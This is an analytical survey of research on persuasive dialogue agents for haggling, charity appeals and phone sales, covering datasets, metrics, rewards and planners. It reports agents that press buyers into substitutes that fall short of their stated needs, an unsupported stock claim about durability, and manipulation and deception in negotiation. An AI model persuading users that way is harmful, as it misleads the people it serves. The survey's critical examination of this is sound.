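# Persuasive dialogue systems whose goals conflict with those of the person they talk to

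## Persuasion between parties with conflicting goals: the basic ideas

A persuasive dialogue system is a computer program that talks with someone to change what they believe or decide. It may haggle over a used car, ask for a donation to charity, press for repayment of a debt, or recommend a phone other than the one the customer came in for. The program is called the persuader and the other party the counterpart, who may be a person but in research is very often a second program playing a person. The persuader and counterpart want at least partly different things, a situation that most dialogue systems are not designed to handle.

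### Shared goals and conflicting ones

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation meant to complete a specific task, such as reserving a table or finding out when the next bus leaves. A typical program matches each thing the user says to an intent (reserve a table) and fills a set of slots (four people, Friday, eight o'clock). This method relies on the user's cooperation. A diner who forgets to mention the time will supply it when asked, and has no reason to hide it or lie about it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2019) observe in *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* that users in these tasks have clear and explicit intentions, so a fixed list of intents can cover most of what they say.

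Developers train large language models to follow instructions. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* that agents built on these models therefore tend to accommodate the user, even when the agent's job is to steer the conversation towards a different goal.

Non-collaborative dialogue is dialogue between parties whose goals conflict. Li and colleagues give three examples: asking for a donation, negotiating a price, and fending off a scammer. *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the two sides have a conflict of interest but still try to reach an agreement, and the system aims for one that favours itself. This excludes the scammer example, because the program Li and colleagues built for it keeps the scammer busy and draws out the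 scammer's own details rather than seeking an agreement.

Conflicting goals also change what people talk about. A person with no stake in the persuader's goal changes the subject, tests the persuader, or asks for its opinions. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, someone asked to donate responds by asking how the system feels about war. Repeating the request would ignore the question, and earlier research had found that people tend to leave when a system does that. The better reply condemns war and then mentions the children a donation would help. Because such small talk builds trust, Shi, Li and colleagues' *Refine and Imitate* puts persuasion systems in a separate class, with both a task to complete and a social side to manage.

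Philosophers of argument use "persuasion" more strictly. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) follows a typology by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe that lists persuasion and negotiation as separate types of dialogue. In this typology, persuasion starts from a conflict of opinions and can end when one party retracts the original claim. Haggling needs no retraction, since two people can agree on a price while disagreeing about everything else. But real haggling includes many attempts to change the other side's mind, and research on dialogue systems usually treats persuasion and negotiation together.

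Researchers use the word "adversarial" for conflicts that have little in common. One is a conflict over price, where each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2019) calls this "distributive" or win-lose bargaining, in which the parties "adversarially promote their own interests". It contrasts this with "integrative" bargaining, in which the parties look for terms that benefit both, and notes that good negotiators mix the two.

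In goal unavailability, by contrast, the user wants something that the system cannot supply. Tiwari, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Persona or Context?*, call this an adversarial situation too, though the buyer and seller both want a sale and disagree only about which phone. Ordinary assistants fail in this situation, as Raut, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) also found in *Reinforcing personalized persuasion in task-oriented virtual sales assistant*.

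Other counterparts reject the request or the view itself, such as people who do not want to donate or who post hatred of migrants. *Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains a persuader against a "resister" both in conflicts of this kind and in price negotiation. Conflicts over a hostile belief about a group of people often lack the middle point on which both sides can settle when they negotiate a price.

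### A bicycle, and what talk can do to its price

Suppose a seller will take no less than 120 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 160. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no sale, and the total gain they divide is always 160 − 120 = 40. At a price of 150, the seller gains 30 and the buyer 10, and at 130 these shares are reversed. If the buyer's limit were 110, no price would suit both.

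Because neither side knows the other's limit, talk can affect the outcome in several ways. One is by moving the price within the range both would accept. For example, the buyer mentions a similar bicycle for sale across town at 135, and the seller comes down from 150 to match it. The buyer gains the 15 that the seller gives up, and the bicycle's value doesn't change.

Talk can also change what the buyer thinks the bicycle is worth. Suppose she had assumed that the brakes were old, and the seller produces a receipt for new ones. She would now pay up to 180, and they settle on 165. The seller gains 45, which is more than at 150. The buyer gains 15, which seems better than the deal at 150 only because she had undervalued the bicycle. The brakes were new all along, so at 150 she would have gained 30. The honest information has cost her 15. If the seller had been holding out for 165 from the start,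 the receipt would have helped her, because without it she would have walked away from a good purchase.

Finally, talk can create a false belief. If the brakes are old but the seller says they are new, the buyer may pay 170 for a bicycle that is worth 160 to her. The seller then gains 50, and the buyer is 10 worse off than if she had not bought it. The total gain is still 40, so the lie has created no value.

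| What happens | Price | True worth to the buyer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They haggle, nothing more | 150 | 160 | 30 | 10 |
| Buyer cites a cheaper bicycle | 135 | 160 | 15 | 25 |
| Seller proves the brakes are new | 165 | 180 | 45 | 15 |
| Seller lies about the brakes | 170 | 160 | 50 | −10 |

Wang, Tian and colleagues model non-collaborative dialogue as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. This fits the division of the 40 but not the question of whether a sale takes place at all, since both sides lose if the talks collapse. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) allows for this in its scoring. When its self-interested programs strike a deal, the buyer's and seller's scores add up to zero at every price, but each gets −1 if there is no deal.

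### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is the widest of these terms. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define it as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works by threats and other irresistible incentives. They call persuasion rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence, such as the seller's receipt.

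Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade users' autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. They treat deception, the instilling of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation, and the lie about the brakes is an example of deception.

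A speaker can manipulate someone without lying. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A seller can exploit this by truthfully telling a buyer that someone else is coming to see the bicycle at six o'clock, then dwelling on how the buyer will feel when it is gone.

The result alone therefore does not show which kind of influence produced it, so one has to look at the means. The price drop from 150 to 135 looks the same whether the cheaper bicycle across town exists or the buyer made it up.

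Researchers disagree about what counts as persuasion. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, treats persuasion and manipulation as entirely separate. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed and colleagues cite other authors who also restrict the word to rational persuasion, and some who extend it to force and threats. A finding that a system "persuades" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

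Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert and intentional. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a well-known definition that requires both, but they also cite counterexamples to the requirement of covertness. Requiring intention is a problem for dialogue systems because it is far from clear what it would mean for a program to intend to exploit someone. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AI outputs in terms of their likely effect on the user.

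Emotional appeals may be the hardest case. A charity appeal that makes someone feel guilty might help them grasp a relevant fact, or it might push them into a gift they would reject on reflection. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can properly inform a decision, but they also describe a form of manipulation that triggers feelings against a person's considered judgement. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Honest persuasion doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Someone who follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal may not know about the child's allergy.

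### Three test tasks

Much of the research relies on a few collections of dialogues. For haggling, the usual choice is CraigslistBargain, which He and colleagues built from 1,402 real Craigslist advertisements for items from bicycles to housing. Paid online workers played buyer and seller and produced 6,682 dialogues. Both could see the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50, 70 or 90 per cent of it. Either side could make a formal offer, accept or reject one, or quit.

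That target is an aim, and the instructions don't make it a reservation price. The buyers were not spending their own money, and the sellers did not own the goods. He and colleagues also encouraged the workers to embellish the item, so the data contain talk that a strict definition would count as deceptive. One buyer pleads that their mother is very sick, which the worker presumably made up, since they were not really buying anything.

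The PersuasionForGood dialogues involve small amounts of real money. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers at random and told one worker in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Those being persuaded knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Afterwards, both workers privately entered the amount they would give. The researchers collected 1,017 dialogues, and 54 per cent of those being persuaded donated. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their personality and values.

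In 300 of the dialogues the researchers labelled each of the persuader's sentences with its strategy, meaning the type of persuasive move it makes. They found ten. Seven are appeals:

- logical appeal: reasons and evidence that a gift will help
- emotion appeal: stories, or attempts to arouse empathy, anger or guilt
- credibility appeal: the charity's record and credentials
- foot-in-the-door: a small request first, then a larger one
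- self-modelling: the persuader promises to give too
- personal story: someone's own experience of giving or receiving
- donation information: how the payment works

The remaining three are questions about whether the listener knows the charity, what they think of it, and whether they have given before or have children. The scheme records the type of each move but not whether it is fair, so an emotion appeal gets the same label whether it informs the listener or exploits their guilt.

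*Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) presents DialoCONAN, a dataset of more than 3,000 fictitious dialogues between a person who posts hate speech and someone who works for a non-governmental organisation. The hate speech targets LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, Jews, people of colour or women. Two professionals with over ten years' experience of answering hate online wrote the first 222 dialogues. Programs then recombined existing material, paraphrased it or generated new dialogues, and trained annotators corrected the results. The team did not copy real conversations because hostile readers could have searched for the text and identified the staff, who usually work undercover.

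The replies in DialoCONAN are supposed to use true, fact-based arguments, a much stricter standard than the one for the Craigslist workers. A program can learn from the collection how professionals answer, but the hater's lines are fictional, so it contains no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

### Measures of success

The success rate is the share of dialogues in which the persuader reaches its goal within a fixed number of turns, which Deng and colleagues set at eight. Average turns is the mean number of turns taken to reach the goal, and lower is better. In Deng and colleagues' tests, one language model plays the counterpart and another judges whether the persuader has succeeded, so a high success rate may not carry over to people.

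For haggling, success also depends on the price, since a buyer can get a deal at any time by paying what the seller asks. Researchers therefore use the sale-to-list ratio. Deng and colleagues calculate it from the buyer's side:

(deal price − seller's target) ÷ (buyer's target − seller's target)

In one CraigslistBargain dialogue, the seller lists a television at 275, the buyer's target is 192, and they agree on 225. If the listing price is taken as the seller's target, the ratio is (225 − 275) ÷ (192 − 275) = 0.60, meaning the price moved 60 per cent of the way from the seller's target to the buyer's. Zhou and colleagues, whose program coached sellers, had measured from the buyer's target instead, which gives 0.40 for the same deal. Wang, Tian and colleagues divide the current price by the buyer's target, which gives 1.17. All three measures have the same name, but their values are not comparable.

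Deng and colleagues also score a failed negotiation as 0, so a buyer who sensibly walks away scores the same as one who pays the seller's full target price. The rule also means that the average score combines how often the buyer closes a deal with how good those deals are. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested Deng and colleagues' system as a buyer against a varied set of simulated sellers. It closed a deal in 58 per cent of dialogues, with an average ratio of 0.31. Since failures count as zero, the completed deals must have averaged about 0.53.

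The same measures were still in use in 2026. *UP-NRPA* (2026), which presents a method for planning a persuader's moves, adds a graded version of the success rate for donations that assigns −1 to a refusal, −0.5 to a neutral ending, 0.1 to a favourable inclination and 1 to an agreement to give. A persuader that left every counterpart favourably inclined but without an agreement to give would score 0.1 on this scale and 0 on the ordinary success rate. Both measures depend only on the counterpart's final position, so a donation won with a false claim scores the same as one won with a true claim.

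## Detecting a conflict of goals and steering the user to a substitute

When nothing in stock matches a customer's request, a human sales assistant looks for the closest product and tries to persuade the customer to buy it. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna and Accenture, a consulting firm that also sponsored the work, built a series of programs that try to do the same, mostly for selling phones. Their papers made this situation, called goal unavailability, a research problem with its own data and measures.

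### From changed minds to missing products

*A dynamic goal adapted task oriented dialogue agent* (Tiwari, Saha and colleagues, 2021), the first paper in the series, describes an agent for phone buyers who revise what they want after learning something about a phone. In one example, a buyer asks for a recent phone with at least 6 GB of memory, learns that the agent's suggestion costs 1,150 euros, and asks for something below 500. The agent finds one at 440.

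The agent detects such changes with a classifier that labels the sentiment of each of the buyer's remarks as positive, neutral or negative. If a negative remark is feedback on the phone, the agent adds the new requirement to the buyer's list and searches again. Any other negative remark does not change the list but counts against the agent's last action. A dialogue counted as successful only if, within 20 turns, the agent found a phone that met the buyer's own specification and answered all the buyer's questions. The best version succeeded in 89 per cent of test dialogues.

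By that definition, no agent can succeed if the shop does not stock the phone. *A persona aware persuasive dialogue policy for dynamic and co-operative goal setting* (Tiwari, Saha and colleagues, 2022) therefore added one component that proposes a similar product and another that argues for it, using what the agent knows about the buyer. It also set a commercial target, the ratio of sales to visits. *Persona or Context?*, published later in 2022 by Tiwari and largely the same team, kept this design but made the agent choose its type of argument based on the conversation.

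### Inside the 2022 agent

*Persona or Context?* gives the example of a buyer who trusts only Nokia and wants a large display and a main camera of at least 16 megapixels. The agent suggests the Lumia 1520. The buyer asks how much memory it has, sends a picture of a colour they would prefer, and learns that the phone has 2 GB of memory, but they need at least 4 GB.

The system first interprets the buyer's message. One model identifies the intent (here, stating a requirement) and the slots (here, memory). Other models classify the buyer's sentiment and anything shown in a picture. In tests, the models correctly identified about 80 per cent of intents, 78 per cent of slots and 87 per cent of sentiments. If the errors were independent, all three would be correct only about 54 per cent of the time.

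The state tracker adds these results to a running record of the conversation. The goal controller then checks the record and detects a conflict when the buyer reacts negatively and no product in the database meets all the requirements. It then picks a substitute, in this case the Nokia 6, which has 3 GB.

The goal persuader selects how to argue for the substitute. It combines the buyer's sentiment and profile with the output of a classifier, which assigns one of five types of appeal or a "default" label. Judging by the paper's examples, a credibility appeal praises the brand, a logical appeal lists features, and an emotional appeal might present the phone as the perfect gift for a girlfriend who takes photographs. A persona-based appeal uses details from the buyer's profile, such as a favourite colour. A personal appeal, despite its name, cites good reviews.

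The policy learner, a neural network, makes the final choice among 55 actions, which include asking for a requirement, giving a fact, persuading and persuading again. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and picks the one with the highest estimate. A template turns that action into a sentence. Later persuasive dialogue systems often use planners built on large language models to choose the action.

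When the buyer objects that 3 GB of memory is too little, the agent replies that the phone is highly rated and that Nokia is the most reliable brand. The buyer says that 4 GB would still be nice. The agent answers that phones from many other brands with the same memory do not perform as well over time, and that the buyer should buy this one "without a second thought". The buyer agrees, and the agent never returns to colour.

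Its database has fields such as brand, battery, memory and price, but none for durability. The line about other brands also appears word for word among the paper's general examples of a credibility appeal, so it is a stock sentence that isn't based on data about the Nokia 6.

### Which phone is nearest

The goal controller divides the buyer's requirements into those the shop can meet, *Gₐ*, and those it cannot, *Gᵤ*. It collects all products that satisfy *Gₐ* and calls this set *M*. The new goal is then

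*G′* = argminⱼ Σᵤ deviation(*Mⱼ*, *Gᵤ*)

For each candidate phone *j*, the controller adds up the deviations from the unmet requirements, and it offers the phone with the smallest total. In the example, *Gₐ* contains the Nokia brand, the camera and the display, and *Gᵤ* contains only the memory:

- Lumia 1520: 4 − 2 = 2 GB short
- Nokia 6: 4 − 3 = 1 GB short

The Nokia 6 is the closest match, and almost any way of measuring the deviation would give this answer because only one requirement is unmet. With two, the units matter. Suppose one phone is 1 GB short of the required 4 GB and another costs 30 euros more than the buyer's limit of 300. In raw numbers, the second phone's deviation is thirty times as large. As a share of each requirement, however, the second phone misses by 10 per cent and the first by 25, so the second is the better match. Tiwari and colleagues give no formula for the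 deviation, so their rule does not settle such cases.

The earlier choice of which requirements to include in *Gᵤ* matters more. Other makers sell phones with 4 GB or more, but Nokia does not, so the agent could have kept the 4 GB requirement and given up the brand. Keeping Nokia is sensible for a buyer who has said they trust nothing else, but the formula does not rank requirements, and in the example the agent does not ask the buyer which one they would rather relax.

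### What the agent earns points for

The policy learner trains by trial and error on a simulated buyer, in 500 rounds of 100 dialogues each. It receives the sum of three rewards:

- The task reward for a sale is 3 × (20 − *n*), where *n* is the number of turns, so a sale after 12 turns earns 24. A failed dialogue costs 5, each requirement the agent learns earns 2, and any other turn costs 1.
- The sentiment reward depends on *p*, the classifier's confidence in its label. A negative reaction costs 2*p*, and a neutral or positive one earns *p*.
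- The persona reward applies only when the goal is unavailable. An appeal that matches the buyer's profile earns 10 unless the buyer reacts negatively, and a mismatched appeal costs 20. If persuasion goes on beyond a set number of turns, a positive reaction earns 5 and a negative one costs 5.

These numbers put great weight on the profile. The penalty for one mismatched appeal is four times the penalty for losing the sale. An extra matched appeal that gets a neutral reply adds at least 10 points, while the extra turn subtracts about 4, so the agent can gain by prolonging the persuasion a little before it closes. It gets these points for matching the profile, whether or not that helps to persuade anyone.

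Tiwari and colleagues tested the importance of each reward by halving its weight. Halving the task reward caused the largest drop in the success rate, from 0.702 to 0.512. The rate was 0.651 with the sentiment reward halved and 0.695 with the persona reward halved. But it was 0.697 with both halved, so the drop for sentiment alone may be partly due to chance. They never removed a reward completely, so the results don't show whether the agent needs the persona reward at all.

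### Does the persuasion work?

| Agent | Success rate | Average turns | PMeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 0.289 | 10.38 | −0.0534 |
| Always the persona-based strategy | 0.626 | 12.17 | 0.0024 |
| Strategy chosen from context (double deep Q-network) | 0.675 | 12.37 | 0.0032 |
| Strategy chosen from context (deep Q-network) | 0.702 | 11.85 | 0.0047 |

The two agents at the bottom differ only in their learning algorithm. The 2021 agent, which had done well with buyers who change their minds, scored 0.365 on this task.

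Most of the improvement comes from persuading at all, which adds 33.7 percentage points. Choosing the strategy from context adds another 7.6 points with one algorithm and 4.9 with the other.

The first gap is large partly because the test is designed so that a dialogue about an unavailable phone fails without persuasion. The persuading agent's advantage depends on how readily the simulated buyer gives in, and Tiwari and colleagues do not explain what makes the buyer give in. They also did not test an agent that offers the Nokia 6, says that it has 3 GB, and leaves the decision to the buyer. If buyers often accept a near match, such an agent would make many of the same sales without persuasive appeals.

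The classifier that chooses the strategy becomes much more accurate as it receives more of the conversation. Given only the buyer's latest utterance, it was right 34 per cent of the time, or 37 per cent with an attention mechanism, which lets a model give more weight to the relevant words. Adding one earlier turn raised this to 41 per cent, two to 55 per cent and three to 67 per cent. With the whole conversation, it reached 90 per cent. This makes sense because a buyer who mentions their trust in Nokia at the start may not repeat it when they object to the memory. But an answer counted as right if it matched the strategy that annotators used when they wrote the dialogue, so the classifier's accuracy does not show that its choices persuade real buyers.

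The paper measures persuasive ability with its own metric, the Persuasiveness Measurement Rate (PMeR). In each turn, the agent gains 0.3 if it persuades with an attribute that matches the buyer's profile and loses 0.3 if the buyer reacts negatively. Successful persuasion adds 1 and failed persuasion subtracts 1. PMeR is the total divided by the number of turns.

Suppose two agents sell the same phone in 12 turns and neither annoys the buyer, but one of them makes two appeals that match the buyer's profile. That agent scores (1 + 0.6) ÷ 12 = 0.133, which is 60 per cent higher than the other's 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083, for the same result. A higher PMeR is therefore poor evidence that personalisation persuades, because the formula adds points for personalised appeals whether or not they affect the sale.

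The agent that always uses the persona-based strategy also receives this bonus, so the bonus alone cannot explain why the context-based agents score even higher. But the differences among the three are tiny. Multiplying the scores of 0.0024 and 0.0047 by the average number of turns gives about 0.03 and 0.06 points per dialogue, where one successful persuasion is worth 1 point.

Three researchers from the authors' institution also scored 100 test dialogues from 0 to 5 for qualities such as persuasiveness, coherence and naturalness. They may have been generous to their colleagues' work. Because none of them was buying a phone, their scores can show how persuasive a conversation looks to a reader, but not whether it would change that reader's mind.

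### One language model in place of the pipeline

In a chain of separate modules, errors in one module carry over to the next. Raut and colleagues cited this problem when they replaced the chain with a single language model in 2023. They used DistilGPT2, a compressed version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 that is very small by current standards. Their system, USBAR, adds the buyer's sentiment to an earlier system, UBAR.

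At each turn, the model writes one word describing the buyer's sentiment, then a list of the buyer's requirements so far. The program looks up how many products match. The model then writes the action it will take, such as an emotional appeal, followed by the reply, with placeholders that the program fills from the database. All this text becomes part of the input for the next turn, so each reply can take into account the strategies already tried.

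The basic version tended to repeat itself and lose the thread, especially when the buyer objected several times in a row. Raut and colleagues added four scores to the training, which they call rewards although two of them are penalties:

- a penalty for using the same words in reply after reply
- a reward for resembling the reply a human wrote at that point
- a reward if a second classifier recognises the chosen action in the reply
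- a penalty of 1 when the buyer is negative for three or more turns in a row

The paper's formula adds these scores, with suitable signs, to the model's ordinary training error. Training works by calculating how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would alter the error. A score computed from finished words usually stays the same under such a change, so adding it usually doesn't affect how training adjusts the parameters. Reinforcement learning normally solves this problem by raising the probability of replies that score well and lowering that of replies that score badly. The published formula has no such step, so it is hard to tell how the rewards produced the improvements that the paper reports.

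Those improvements appear in the human evaluation:

| Model | Share of requirements met | Repetition (lower is better) | Personalised persuasion (out of 5) | Share of replies that are grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 0.67 | 0.35 | 2.31 | 0.873 |
| USBAR | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.913 |
| USBAR with the first two rewards | 0.74 | 0.27 | 2.87 | 0.943 |
| USBAR with all four rewards | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.93 | 0.956 |

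Adding the sentiment reward made little difference except to grammar. Most of the other improvements came with the first two rewards. For personalised persuasion, even the best version scored only slightly above the 2.5 that raters gave a neutral reply. Its word overlap with human replies was 0.24, compared with 0.15 for UBAR. None of these measures records whether the buyer accepts the substitute, so the paper doesn't show that the improved replies persuaded anyone.

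The classifier used for the third reward was only 69 per cent accurate at identifying which of the five appeals a reply contained. Raut and colleagues blame its errors for cases in which the model chose an emotional appeal but then wrote something else.

They also used meta-learning, which trains a model on several kinds of product so that it can adapt to a new one with little further training. They left out tablets, cameras and laptops in turn and tested the model on the missing category. For laptops, meta-learning raised the share of requirements met from 0.33 to 0.41 with no training on that category, and from 0.41 to 0.46 with brief training. For cameras, it raised the share by 0.02 with no training and did not raise it with brief training.

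The newer system chooses substitutes more crudely than the older one, because it ignores the buyer's latest requirement when it recommends another product. In the Nokia case, it would drop the 4 GB requirement. The Lumia 1520 and the Nokia 6 would then match equally well, and the system would have no basis for ranking the one with more memory higher. Raut and colleagues list this as a limitation.

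USBAR's free text is more relevant than UBAR's but not always more truthful. In one sample, a buyer keeps complaining about low memory and UBAR keeps praising the colour. USBAR first mentions the storage, then says a good processor will prevent every problem. This addresses the complaint, but a good processor can't make up for every shortage of memory.

### Two names for one corpus

Both systems use dialogues that the group had written for the purpose. Tiwari and colleagues call their collection PPMD, and Raut and colleagues call theirs PPD. Each has 1,031 dialogues, 11,602 utterances and 5,937 different words. Both also have an inter-annotator kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A caption in the 2022 paper even uses the name PPD.

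The 2022 and 2023 papers almost certainly use the same dialogues, with 1,861 images added for PPMD, so they are not independent tests on separate data. The 2022 paper mentions phones and tablets, while the 2023 paper adds cameras, computers and laptops. But the 2022 paper's example of a logical appeal describes a "phone" with a Radeon Pro graphics chip and a 15.4-inch display, which suggests that the collection already included laptops.

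Five annotators wrote most of the dialogues, working in pairs with one playing the seller and the other a buyer. The buyer followed a profile from a survey of 100 people, with details such as age, profession and favourite brand. The systems therefore learned how buyers give in largely from what five people imagined.

In *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset*, Hentona, Baba and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier sales dialogue collections, including one by the Patna group, for using conversations between two humans, not recording how willing the buyer was, and restricting whether the buyer could decline to buy. In their own study, 109 people chatted about fictional earphones with an experienced salesperson whom they believed to be a program. They could leave at any time, and afterwards they rated the effect of each of the seller's messages.

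A larger share of off-putting messages was associated with a weaker intention to buy, while the share of encouraging messages made almost no difference. If the same holds for phones, an agent that persuades again after every objection may put buyers off more than a well-chosen appeal can make up for.

### Success for whom?

The 2021 agent had to meet the buyer's own specification, but the 2022 agent also succeeds if a buyer who says they need at least 4 GB accepts 3. Tiwari and colleagues defend this by arguing that people often prefer overlooking a small mismatch to getting nothing. They offer no data for this, but it is plausible, since someone whose old phone has broken may well prefer a 3 GB Nokia to no phone.

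The buyer's "at least 4 GB" may be an aim, like a target price in a haggling task, or a limit, like a reservation price. If it is an aim, the agent has helped the buyer find an acceptable phone, but if it is a limit, the agent has talked them into one that does not do what they need. The success rate does not distinguish between these cases. Researchers could do so by checking whether buyers keep the phone, or whether they would still choose it after seeing a 4 GB phone from another maker.

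Later work has favored the seller more openly. *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures persuasion by the share of accepted products that cost more than the buyer's budget.

Hentona and colleagues count a dialogue as successful if the person's intention to buy rises on a seven-point scale, which at least records the buyer's own view. They had 48 people talk to four programs that were selling earphones. Three were versions of GPT-3.5 trained on the researchers' sales dialogues, and they succeeded in 23, 33 and 44 per cent of conversations. The fourth was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 with no such training, goal controller or trained policy. It succeeded in 58 per cent, about the same as human salespeople had achieved with other participants. However, the earphones were fictional and nobody had to pay for them.

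## Choosing the next persuasive move and wording it

In every turn, a persuader has to decide what to do and how to say it. A neural network can learn both at once by imitating human dialogues word by word. In 2018 He and colleagues argued for separating the two decisions, because developers can hardly see or control the strategy of such a network, and its language tends to break down if they then train it to negotiate better prices.

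### One haggling turn, step by step

One haggling program has a parser, a planner and a generator. In a CraigslistBargain dialogue about a television listed at $275, the buyer says the price is a little high for a ten-year-old set and suggests $150. The parser, a short list of keyword rules, recognises this as a first offer and reduces the message to propose(150).

The planner receives the acts so far (greet, greet, inquire, inform, propose) and the details of the sale, but not the wording of the messages, and predicts the next act from how human dialogues continued. It represents prices on a scale where the seller's target of 275 is 1 and an assumed floor of 192.50, 70 per cent of the listing price, is 0. The human seller in this dialogue countered with 245, which is 0.64 on that scale. In a hybrid version, the learned model picks only the type of act, and a rule sets the price halfway between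 the two current offers, 275 and 150, which gives 212.50.

The generator receives counter(212.50) and the full text of the conversation. It searches the human dialogues for counter-offers that answered a proposal, ranks them by how closely the preceding message resembles the buyer's, samples one of the best matches and fills in the new price, producing a reply such as "How about $212.50?" It needs the full text because the acts leave out most of the meaning. The label "inform", for example, does not record whether the buyer asked about scratches or delivery.

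Online workers then chatted with the programs or with each other. In the results below, utility is 1 when a side gets its target price and 0 when the agreed price is midway between the two targets.

| Who negotiates | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Talks ending in a deal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Imitates words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
| Imitates acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
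| Imitates acts, with the price rule | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Words, then trained for price | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Acts, then trained for price | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |

The average utilities must include only completed deals, since a program that fails in most of its negotiations could not otherwise average 1.00. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the hybrid has the highest average at −0.08, followed by humans at −0.15, and the act-based program trained for price has the lowest at −0.56.

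Separating the choice of move from its wording protected the language. After price training, three sentences made up 82 per cent of everything the word-based program wrote, and it almost always opened with "i can pick it up". The act-based program stayed coherent but would not compromise, and people walked away. It was trained against a simulated partner that often gave in after a few refusals.

### Reasoning, searching and training

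Large language models can put almost any act into words, so later research has concentrated on choosing the act. ProCoT (proactive chain-of-thought), introduced in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, does this without extra training. The model receives a single prompt containing the task, the conversation so far and a list of permitted acts, with instructions to analyse how the negotiation stands, then name an act, then write the reply.

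Raters scored ChatGPT's replies as the seller from 0 to 2 for persuasiveness. The replies scored 1.24 with a plain prompt, 1.43 with ProCoT, and 1.54 when the researchers gave the model the acts and strategies a human seller had used at that point. The asking prices followed the same order, at 48, 54 and 64 per cent of the way from the buyer's target up to the listing price. ChatGPT could evidently carry out a better strategy than it chose. With a plain prompt it often accepted offers it should have countered, and with ProCoT it leaned towards counter-offers even where the human seller had done something else. These figures describe single replies, so they do not show the final sale price.

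ProCoT also scored poorly at predicting the human's act, but a mismatch is not always a mistake, because people make different moves in the same position. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, tried to train classifiers to predict the persuader's next act in PersuasionForGood, the charity dialogues. The best reached 25 per cent accuracy. Their planner, GDP-Zero, therefore looks ahead instead of imitating. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go, and ChatGPT plays every part:

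1. From the current conversation, the search picks an act to try.
2. ChatGPT writes the persuader's line for that act and the listener's answer.
3. When the search reaches a new position, ChatGPT proposes likely next acts. The program then adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and has ChatGPT answer it several times as the listener. The answers give the position a value.
4. The program averages this value into the score of every act on the path and starts again.

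In step 1, it picks the act with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × √(Σ*N*) ÷ (1 + *N*(*a*))

where *Q* is the act's average value so far, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, Σ*N* is the total for all acts, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried an emotion appeal six times (average value 0.6), a logical appeal twice (0.5) and a credibility appeal once (0.4). The total is 9, so the three acts score 1.03, 1.50 and 1.90. The credibility appeal comes next, although it has done worst so far, because one trial says little about it.

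After the last search round, the program picks the act it has tried most often and sends the best line it has already written for that act. The tree stores sequences of acts rather than fixed sentences, so the search can simulate several replies to the same act, and a single implausible reply has less effect on the choice.

GDP-Zero's search is slow. In a comparison over 154 turns, with ChatGPT as judge, its replies beat plain ChatGPT's 51 per cent of the time after 10 rounds of search, which took 36 seconds per turn. After 50 rounds they won 59 per cent of the time, but each turn took 740 seconds, and few people would wait that long for a reply. Online workers who talked to both systems' chatbots rated GDP-Zero more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The workers put their probability of donating at 0.79 with GDP-Zero and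 0.73 with plain ChatGPT, but this difference was not statistically significant with about 40 people per system.

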